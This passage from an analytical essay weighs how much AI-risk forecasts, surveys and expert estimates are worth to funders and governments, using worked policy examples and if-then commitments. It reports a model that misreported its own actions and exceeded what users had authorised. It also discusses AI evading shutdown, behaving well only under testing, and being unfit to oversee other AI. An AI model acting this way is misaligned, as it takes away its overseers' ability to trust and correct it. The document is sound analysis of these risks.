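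His critics dispute different premises. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's precautions are anywhere near good enough. If he is right, Anthropic's risk may not be much lower than its rivals'. If Anthropic's risk were 14% and a rival's 15%, for example, the company should keep building only if it is more than 93% sure that somebody else would build in its place.

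## When is a better estimate worth paying for?

Anthropic and its critics disagree about quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much safer the company is than its rivals. Research to improve these estimates takes money and time, and whether it is worth paying for depends on its information value, which is how much it is expected to improve the decision. Forecasters also use the phrase "value of information" to mean how much they expect their own probability to move, and this can be large when the information value is zero. Suppose the government that had to choose between doing nothing, a moderate policy and a strict one puts the risk at 40%. It should adopt the strict policy at any risk above 18.75%, so a study that will move its estimate to either 20% or 60% has no information value, because the strict policy is the right choice in both cases.

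### What would change the forecasters' minds?

The estimates of 20% and 0.12% quoted at the start come from a project that measured changes in belief. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the project began, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant at 25%.

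The two groups hardly converged, although the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

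The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change people's estimates. For each of the most promising ones, participants forecast the probability that the answer would be yes, and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The organisers calculated the risk if the answer was no.

Suppose a participant called Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is 20%, as it has to be. Her score for the question is the amount by which she expects her uncertainty to fall:

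score = *H*(20%) − [ 0.35 × *H*(28%) + 0.65 × *H*(15.7%) ],

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). This quantity, called entropy, is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest when *p* is 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is 0.217 now and will average about 0.213 once she knows the answer, so the score is 0.0045. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.217. The question is therefore about 2% as informative as the oracle.

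This score is the value of information for one kind of decision, in which Alice only has to publish a probability and is paid according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happens. It equals her expected gain from learning the answer. The variance share plays the same role under quadratic loss.

By this measure, the best question for the worried group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own risk estimates had halved. For the group's median member, it was 2.4% as informative as the oracle. The best question for the sceptics, at 1.2%, was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that such a change would indicate surprising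 new evidence. These questions are hard to use because a funder can't commission the answer and would have to find the evidence that would persuade those people.

Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require developers to test AI systems before deployment. Many questions about what AI will be able to do also scored poorly. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were too late, which does little to show which group is right about extinction.

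A separate score measured how much two people with different views would expect the answer to a question to narrow their disagreement. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

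Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the figure is so low. Events by 2030 may reveal little about the seventy years that follow, and the participants may have missed better questions. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk accounts for the whole 0.1%.

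The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. People who expect it in 2450 could reasonably leave much of the safety work to later generations, and nothing that happens by 2030 is likely to prove them wrong.

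### What do the scores leave out?

The scores don't show how much a decision would improve, because the participants weren't choosing between actions. To estimate that, we can suppose that the government with three policies uses their forecasts to choose one. The table uses the worried group's median forecasts. The last column is the government's expected gain from learning the answer before it chooses a policy, in units where a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000.

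| Question about events by 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Score, compared with the oracle | Gain in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates? | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.4% | 10.2 |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Will there be a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment? | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.5% | 3.4 |
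| Will METR or a similar group find the three dangerous abilities? | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Will companies' yearly investment in AI fall to a quarter of its 2021 level? | 12% | 10% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 4.2 |

Without any of these answers, the government would adopt the strict policy. A war would raise the risk to 40% and the absence of one would lower it to 18.9%, but the strict policy is best in both cases. A collapse in investment would lower the risk to 10%, where the moderate policy is 35 units better than the strict one. There is a 12% chance of this, so the answer is worth 4.2 units, although its score is only a third of the score for the war. (The medians in a row may come from different people, so the exact gains mean little. The risk without a war is also barely above the threshold, but if it were slightly below, the gain would still be tiny.)

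Answering the METR question would do the most to narrow the disagreement between the two groups, but it is worth nothing to this government because it wouldn't change the policy. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which is still below the 1.7% at which the moderate policy becomes worthwhile. A sceptical government would therefore do nothing whatever METR found, and a worried one would adopt the strict policy either way. No answer to any of the other questions would take the median sceptic above 1.7% either.

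If the threshold for action is below both groups' estimates, the groups might already agree about policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. When the organisers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic answered 1% and the median worried participant 32%. If the sceptic who wrote the comment is right about the response, a government has nothing to gain from learning which group's estimate is better.

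The scores also don't measure how effective a policy would be. The median worried participant put the risk at 18% if a proposed set of AI regulations passed and at 27.8% if it didn't, but that doesn't mean regulation would reduce the risk by about 10 points. Most participants seem to have considered what an event would tell them about the world as well as what it would cause. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that governments might pass regulations because AI had become alarming, so a participant could expect more danger in a world with regulations and still think that they help.

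The institute's 2026 survey has a similar limit. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses fast, but the moderate policy is best whichever we use as the baseline risk.

### Which world are we in?

Froolow's model, which Putera credited with concrete advice, focuses on the uncertainty within Carlsmith's argument. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how probable they thought each of six premises was. The premises are a version of Carlsmith's that assumes AGI is invented and excludes catastrophes that people cause on purpose. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI's power growing until nearly everyone has lost control, to 97%, for strong incentives to build AGI. Multiplying the six averages gives a risk of 18.7%.

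Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six premises and multiplies the six answers together. It repeats this 5,000 times, and Bates treats each result as the risk in one world we might be living in. The risk is below 1% in 33.2% of these worlds, below 3% in more than half, and above 35% in 7.6%.

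Many worlds have a low risk because one low answer makes the product low, and a high answer can't make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

The arithmetic mean of the risk across the 5,000 worlds is 9.65%. Bates preferred the geometric mean of odds, which is 1.6%. Calculating it means converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. This is the wrong average for choosing a policy, though it is a reasonable way to combine several forecasters' opinions because it treats the difference between 1% and 0.01% as large. Several readers objected to it, and one gave an example much like the following.

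Suppose a bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, so you should expect to gain $5. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would get about 9%, expect to lose $11, and wrongly turn the bet down. In the three-policy example, each policy's expected loss is also a linear function of the risk, so only the ordinary average matters for a government that must choose now.

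That average can be found without the simulation, because when the premises are drawn independently, the average of their products equals the product of their averages. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the six survey answers gives 9.7%, almost exactly the simulated figure. A funder who can learn nothing more should therefore make the same choice with or without the 5,000 simulated worlds.

The shape of the distribution also changes easily with the method used. Mixing different people's answers assumes that someone who is optimistic about one premise is no more likely to be optimistic about the next. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead raises the ordinary average to about 17%. Dropping the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question raises the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. A model in which AI could cause a catastrophe by several separate routes would produce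 fewer low results, because blocking one route would leave the others open.

The essay's main advice doesn't depend on which average is right. Bates argued that funders should prepare separate strategies for a high-risk and a low-risk world, and spend much more on finding out which one we live in. Bates later compared this to buying a house in an area where one electrician did dangerous work. The average house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, but the chance is 50% for a house he wired and 1% for any other. A buyer who knows only the average might pay for expensive insurance. A buyer who finds out who did the wiring can replace it if it was his, or stop worrying if it wasn't.

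It is less clear which premise a funder should investigate. The summary of an early draft recommends studying whether alignment turns out to be easy, but the results section recommends studying whether people could contain an AI that had begun to gain power. Both recommendations are based on how well a premise separates worlds with a risk below 3% from those with a risk above 35%. This measure is more relevant to a decision than the overall change in the risk estimate, but it leaves out what the funder would do in each world and how much good that would do.

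### How much is the spread worth?

The three-policy example shows why uncertainty about the risk matters as well as its average. In each row below, the average risk is 10%, so the government would adopt the moderate policy if it had to choose now.

| What the risk might be | Value of learning which it is |
|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 0 |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 1.5 units |
| 0.1% (nine chances in ten) or 99.1% (one in ten) | 36.4 units |

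The moderate policy is best at both 9.9% and 10.1%, so the government gains nothing from learning which is true. At 1%, doing nothing is 2 units better than the moderate policy, and at 19% the strict policy is 1 unit better, so learning which is true gains 1.5 units on average. At 0.1%, doing nothing is 4.7 units better than the moderate policy, and at 99.1% the strict policy is 321.4 units better. The average of these two gains, weighted by probability, is 36.4 units, over seven times the cost of the moderate policy. A study that would show which of these last two estimates is true is worth commissioning if it costs less than 36.4 units.

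These three pairs come from another reader of the essay, who used them to argue that spreading out a probability has no value by itself. One can describe any 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball as two draws, the first to pick an urn and the second to pick a ball from it, and choose the urns to produce any of the three pairs. One could even say that there is a 10% chance of living in a world where the catastrophe is certain and a 90% chance of living in one where it is impossible. Learning which world we live in would be worth 37 units, but it would mean foreseeing whether the catastrophe will happen. Dividing the probability among possible worlds is useful only if the worlds differ in something that people can find out in time.

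A survey of probabilities doesn't show whether they do. The two funders would both answer 50%, but only the one who thought alignment was either trivial or impossible could expect to find out which world we are in. For the other, the outcome depended on work nobody had done yet. The spread in the 5,000 worlds comes mainly from disagreement between respondents, so it doesn't show how much anybody could learn.

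A better estimate must also be able to change the decision. The example assumes that the strict policy removes 70% of the risk in every world. Suppose instead that neither policy has any effect where the risk is 99.1%. The government should then do nothing in either world, because at 99.1% neither policy helps and at 0.1% the danger is too small. The value of learning which risk is true falls from 36.4 units to zero, although the two risks are as far apart as before.

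The value of a better estimate also depends on what the unknown fact is about. Suppose three-quarters of the worlds in a model have a very high risk. If this is because alignment is inherently hard there, safety work may be wasted in most worlds. But perhaps alignment fails in those worlds because careless developers with few resources can build AGI, and succeeds in the rest because only well-resourced developers can. People might then be able to change which kind of world they end up in. They could work on keeping the technology out of careless hands without first finding out what will happen.

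If the policies do work equally well everywhere, the distribution in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a government good reason to follow the paper's advice. At an average risk of 9.65%, the government would adopt the moderate policy. In the 7.6% of worlds with a risk above 35%, the strict policy would be at least 65 units better, so finding out whether we are in one of them is worth at least 4.9 units on average. In the 33.2% of worlds with a risk below 1%, doing nothing would save 2 to 5 units, which adds only 0.7 to 1.7 units on average. Most of the value therefore comes from the chance of discovering that we live in a high-risk world, although Bates emphasised that we probably live in a low-risk one.

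### What if the evidence is unreliable or late?

Real studies seldom show for certain whether the risk is high or low. Suppose a study reports one or the other, and is equally likely to be right in either case. The table shows how much the study would be worth to the same government.

| How often the study is right | If the risk is 1% or 19% | If the risk is 0.1% or 99.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.5 units | 36.4 units |
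| 90% | 0 | 23.1 units |
| 75% | 0 | 7.3 units |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

When the risk is either 1% or 19%, a report from the 90% reliable study moves the estimate from 10% to either 2.8% or 17.2%. Both changes are large, but the moderate policy remains best in either case. The study would have to be right more than 96% of the time to have any value.

The 90% reliable study can still be very useful when the risk is either 0.1% or 99.1%. If it reports a high risk, the estimate rises to about 50%, which easily justifies the strict policy. The estimate rises no further because false alarms from the many safe worlds are as common as correct warnings from the few dangerous ones. If the study is only 60% reliable, a warning raises the estimate to just 14%, so the government would keep the moderate policy.

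A safety test may be better at detecting danger than at ruling it out. Suppose a test never gives a false alarm but detects only half of the dangerous worlds, perhaps because some dangerous systems behave well during testing. The test is worth about 16 units, all from the 5% chance that it finds something. If it finds nothing, the risk is still 5.3%, so the government should keep the moderate policy.

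Evidence is also worth less if it arrives late. Suppose the danger and the costs of the policies are spread evenly over ten years, and the government learns nothing just by surviving. A perfect study that takes five years can improve policy only in the last five, so its value halves. If the risk is 0.1% or 99.1%, the study is worth about 18 units instead of 36.

This assumes that the government adopts the moderate policy while it waits. If it does nothing for those five years, it loses another 12.5 units on average. When the risk is either 0.1% or 99.1%, the study is just valuable enough to offset that loss. When the risk is either 1% or 19%, the study is worth 0.75 units after the delay, so the government ends up nearly 12 units worse off than if it had adopted the moderate policy without commissioning a study. In both cases, it should act on its present estimate and change its policy if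 the results justify it.

The most persuasive evidence may itself be a disaster. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see real demonstrations of danger. Among the events that would raise their estimates most was a pair of incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. Even then, the median sceptic would put the risk of an existential catastrophe at only 1.3%. A convincing laboratory test would be much more useful, even if it led to the same estimate, because a society that waits for deaths has already suffered part of the harm it wanted to avoid.

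### Naming the thresholds in advance

A funder can make research on the risk more useful by announcing what results would change its mind. In 2022, the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views about AI, and *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* was an entry. The fund estimated a 15% chance that AGI, if built, would lead to a catastrophe through loss of control. Bates reports that the fund considered a move to 7% or 35% a major change, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would substantially change its direction.

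With these figures, anybody could check whether an argument mattered to the fund before spending months on it. An excellent essay that lowered the estimate from 15% to 10% would still fall short of what the fund called a major change. The figures also show why the entrants and their readers argued so much about averages. The result of *'Dissolving' AI Risk* was 1.6% by one average, below even the 3% mark, but 9.65% by the ordinary average, still above 7%. Since the ordinary average is the right one for most decisions about grants, the essay probably gave the fund little reason to change its estimate. It gave a better reason to pay for research into which world we are in, but a prize for moving the estimate doesn't directly reward that.

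FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the fund closed, so nobody found out whether it would have kept to its thresholds. The thresholds concerned only the size of the risk, but how far anyone could reduce it also mattered to the fund's grants. If an entrant had proved that the fund's projects had no effect on the risk, the estimate would have stayed at 15%, but the fund would have had a stronger reason to stop funding those projects than if the estimate had fallen to 7%.

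## How can priorities be set when no estimate is trusted?

The Future Fund offered prizes because it thought a good argument could improve its estimate of the risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that any argument can produce an estimate good enough for a government to act on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that because a government can limit people's freedom, it owes them reasons they can examine. For example, it can't justify forbidding a company to publish a model for anyone to download by citing an estimate that nobody can explain. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts for their own plans.

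### Where could a probability come from?

Most risk estimates come from past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often drivers in the same city crash, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of human extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anybody can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

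A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often a large one should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technology and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of possible harms from AI, describes p(doom) as a subjective figure with no standard method of calculation.

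That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the institute's graph. They gave these estimates after months of trying to persuade each other. The government in the three-policy example would do nothing at 0.38% but adopt the moderate policy at 3%.

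Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions are almost no evidence of their skill with very rare events, which would make those records a poor basis for deciding whose estimate to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it. The other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two differ only on the rarest events, and only slightly even there, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, using the logarithmic score, that the first forecaster is better.

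This calculation makes the problem look harder than it is, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that we compare only their total scores. We could instead look only at the events that the second forecaster put at 1%. If those forecasts were accurate, the chance that 300 unrelated events of this kind would all fail to happen is about 5%. A few hundred questions can therefore expose a large exaggeration. But the questions would be about elections or epidemics, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument here, that skill at predicting those may not carry over to AI.

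Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score may also raise estimates, because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. They infer that a forecaster with a wide range in mind should report the higher end of it, though they explain in a note that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range, which can be far above the median. The mean is the right average for choosing a policy, as it was with Bates's simulated worlds, so rewarding it isn't a fault in forecasts made for that purpose.

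### Policies that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are "helpful even if the risk is negligible". The wastewater monitoring in Shulman and Thornley's package would probably qualify, since it also detects ordinary diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, claiming that these would probably increase existential risk, but they leave the argument for a later essay.

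One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader was happy with policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought governments should also check whether those policies help if the risk is high.

The three policies show why that second check matters. At zero risk, the moderate policy costs 5 units and prevents nothing, so only doing nothing is acceptable. If the moderate policy also had everyday benefits worth 6 units, such as fewer data thefts, it would have a net benefit of 1 unit at zero risk and be better than doing nothing at every level of risk. But at a 30% risk it would leave an expected loss of 209 units, compared with 170 under the strict policy. A government that considered only policies with a net benefit at zero risk would never consider the strict one.

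Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, as they do about biased estimates, that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict other people. This is a reasonable political principle, but the loss from following it depends on the risk. In the original example, a government that refuses the strict policy on this principle loses nothing if the risk is below 18.75%, and loses 45 units if it is 30%.

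Another reader thought the problem lay in what p(doom) measures. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no natural baseline of this kind, because the danger exists only if people build it. Companies also work on making AI controllable anyway, since customers want products that do as they ask. A government can still ask forecasters for the risk with and without a particular policy, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But the lack of a baseline may explain some of the disagreement about p(doom), since two people who give different numbers may be assuming different amounts of future safety work.

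### How much is evidence, and how much is ignorance?

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests asking experts for more than a probability. He gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and are asked how likely the next roll is to show a star.

You have seen three of the six sides, and one has a star. The evidence therefore supports a star to a degree of 1/6, or 17%, which Lohn calls Belief. Two of the sides you have seen have no star, so up to four of the six could have one, or 67%, which he calls Plausibility. If you had to give a single probability, you might say a third, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three sides you haven't seen, and it shrinks as you see more of them.

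Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out ignorance. An estimate of 25% could therefore come from an expert with 25% certainty of catastrophe, 75% certainty of no catastrophe and no ignorance, or from one with 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. The first expert thinks catastrophe is fairly implausible, while the second has hardly any evidence and can't rule it out.

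The worried experts and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration could have agreed about the evidence for a catastrophe and still given different estimates. If both groups had a Belief of 0.05%, the sceptics could have arrived at 0.1% because they had strong evidence against a catastrophe, and the worried group at 25% because they had almost no evidence either way. Lohn doubts that this happened, since both groups' arguments suggest that the worried group also saw more evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it. He recommends that policymakers always ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

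Combining several experts' estimates is harder. In another of Lohn's examples, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The result depends on what they meant by the other 85% and 80%, and on how the analyst handles conflict, where one expert expects the catastrophe and the other rules it out. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

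| How the analyst treats the two experts | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
| As in the second row, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8% | 58% |

An analyst can therefore turn the same two answers into a Belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities, but he thinks the extra questions would still help people understand each other.

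Lohn doesn't propose a way to choose a policy from these numbers. The expert with 99.6% ignorance therefore has a Plausibility of 99.7%. The range from 0.1% to 99.7% describes that ignorance much better than 25% does. But if the government treats those two figures as the lowest and highest possible risks (which Lohn warns isn't always valid), each of its three policies is best somewhere in the range.

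### What if we give every possibility an equal chance?

People sometimes turn ignorance into a probability by treating all the possibilities as equally likely. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity survives if any one of four protections works: AI stops improving for technical reasons, people ban research into very powerful AI, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals would. If each protection has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

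Grossi points out that the fourth protection, oversight, may itself use AI. If powerful AI has dangerous goals, people can't rely on it to watch other AI, so that part of oversight fails. If half the oversight methods need trustworthy AI, oversight's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises to about 9.4%, an increase of half (Grossi says roughly a third). If a third of the methods also depend on a ban, the risk becomes 10.4%.

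But there might also be protections that nobody has thought of. Adding one with a 50% chance of failing halves the original 6.25% to about 3.1%, and adding four lowers it to 0.39%. None of these steps reflects new knowledge about AI, yet the government would do nothing at 0.39% and adopt the moderate policy at 10.4%. Grossi concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving the unknown protections a number, or even a range, so any figure for the total risk depends on an assumption about them.

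He also argues that the model omits ways in which trying to avoid a danger can increase it. On one view, nuclear research lost its funding after accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima, so we still use old reactors that are less safe than the ones people could have developed. A ban on AI might likewise cut off research without stopping somebody from building a powerful system, leaving everyone with outdated methods for controlling it. The strict policy would then do harm even if the risk was high to begin with.

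### Choosing the smallest regret

A government can use the minimax regret rule to compare policies without saying how likely each level of risk is. A policy's regret at a given level of risk is its loss minus the loss from the best policy for that level. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the table, the government thinks the risk could be 0.1%, 5% or 30% and won't say which is more likely.

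| Policy | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 5% | Regret at 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 10 | 130 | 130 |
| Moderate policy | 4.7 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Strict policy | 79.3 | 55 | 0 | 79.3 |

At a 30% risk, for example, the expected loss is 300 units from doing nothing and 170 under the strict policy, so the regret from doing nothing is 130. The moderate policy has the lowest maximum regret. A more pessimistic government might try to minimise its maximum loss instead. Every policy does worst at the 30% risk, so that government would compare losses only there and adopt the strict policy.

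Minimax regret doesn't require a probability for each level of risk, but it still depends on the other premises, including each policy's cost and effectiveness. If the strict policy costs 60 units instead of 80, its largest regret falls to 59.3. The moderate policy's largest regret rises to 65, because the strict policy, which is the better choice at 30% risk, now costs less. The choice therefore switches to the strict policy, as it would at any cost below about 63 units. At the original cost, the choice would also switch if the strict policy removed more than about 81% of the risk instead of 70%.

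The range of risks matters even more. If 0.1% stays as the lowest risk, the best policy by this rule depends on the highest one:

- below 3.2%, do nothing
- between 3.2% and 38.6%, adopt the moderate policy
- above 38.6%, adopt the strict policy

Growiec and Prettner declined to predict the true risk because experts' estimates run from 0% to almost 100%. A government that considered that whole range would adopt the strict policy, because its largest possible regret is 80 units, compared with 325 for the moderate policy. A government that listened only to superforecasters might do nothing. Somebody has to decide whose estimates are too extreme to count, and this is hardly easier than estimating the risk.

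Oddly, an option nobody chooses can also change the rule's result. For example, a complete halt might cost 110 units and remove 95% of the risk. Its largest regret is 109, so the government won't choose it. But if the risk is 30%, the halt is the best policy, so adding it to the options raises the moderate policy's regret at that risk from 45 to 90. The strict policy's largest regret is still 79.3, so the government switches to it. A lobbyist who wanted stricter rules could exploit this by proposing an extreme option. When the government minimises expected loss instead, adding an option it doesn't choose never changes its choice.

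### Trying policies out in many futures

Robust decision making extends this comparison to many uncertain premises at once. Its aim is to find a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across the whole range of estimates people think plausible. The analyst calculates how each policy would do in many possible futures, looks for what the failures have in common, then revises the policy and tests it again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method, and water agencies in the western United States have used it to plan for droughts they couldn't predict.

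Grossi's failed ban suggests a second premise for the government to test, that the strict policy will work as planned. If the policy collapses, it still costs 80 units but removes none of the risk. Combining these two outcomes with the three levels of risk gives six futures, though a real study would use a computer to run thousands. The government counts a regret of more than 30 units as a failure.

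| Future | Doing nothing | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.1%, strict policy works | 0 | 4.7 | 79.3 |
| Risk 0.1%, strict policy collapses | 0 | 4.7 | 80 |
| Risk 5%, strict policy works | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| Risk 5%, strict policy collapses | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Risk 30%, strict policy works | 130 | 45 | 0 |
| Risk 30%, strict policy collapses | 85 | 0 | 165 |

Doing nothing fails whenever the risk is 30%. The strict policy fails in five of the six futures, but its chance of failing isn't necessarily five in six, because nobody has said how likely each future is. The moderate policy fails in only one, where the risk is 30% and the strict policy would have worked. The revision should deal with that case.

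The government could start with the moderate policy, spend 3 more units on monitoring, and switch to the strict policy halfway through if a test shows that the risk is 30%. If the danger and the costs are spread evenly over time, this lowers the regret in the problem case from 45 to 25.5. But when the government checks the new plan against all six futures, it finds that the regret is 85.5 if the risk is 30% and the strict policy collapses. The moderate policy had no regret in that future.

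So the government revises the plan again. It will switch to the strict policy only if the test shows a high risk and it has confirmed that it can enforce that policy, perhaps because other countries have signed a treaty and let inspectors in. The largest regret is now 25.5, and the plan doesn't fail in any of the six futures.

This result assumes that the test works. If the test misses the danger, the staged plan's regret in the problem case is 48, slightly worse than the 45 from the moderate policy alone. An analyst who includes futures with a faulty test and judges each plan by its largest regret would therefore go back to the moderate policy. Anybody who prefers the staged plan must think the test is likely enough to work, so the decision again depends on a probability. This probability is at least easier to study than p(doom), because people can try out a test on systems they know to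 be dangerous.

### Acting on what a model does

AI companies already use rules that resemble the staged plan, called if-then commitments. In each one, a company says what it will do if an observable condition is met. The condition is often that a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it without safeguards that prevent it from giving such help. People who disagree about p(doom) can all support this promise.

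In September 2026, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, became the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold required OpenAI to use stronger safeguards but not to stop, and it launched the model the same week. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Whether this rule makes people safer depends mostly on how well those safeguards work, which the threshold doesn't measure.

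At the end of the month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slack off on difficult tasks. These changes may be connected, because a model that is more determined to finish a task may also be more willing to carry on when it should stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

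OpenAI could decide to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch without any estimate of p(doom), but it is harder to tell whether it was following a rule. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original news report didn't name them. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Unless a company publishes its safety standard in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a later model met it or the company lowered it.

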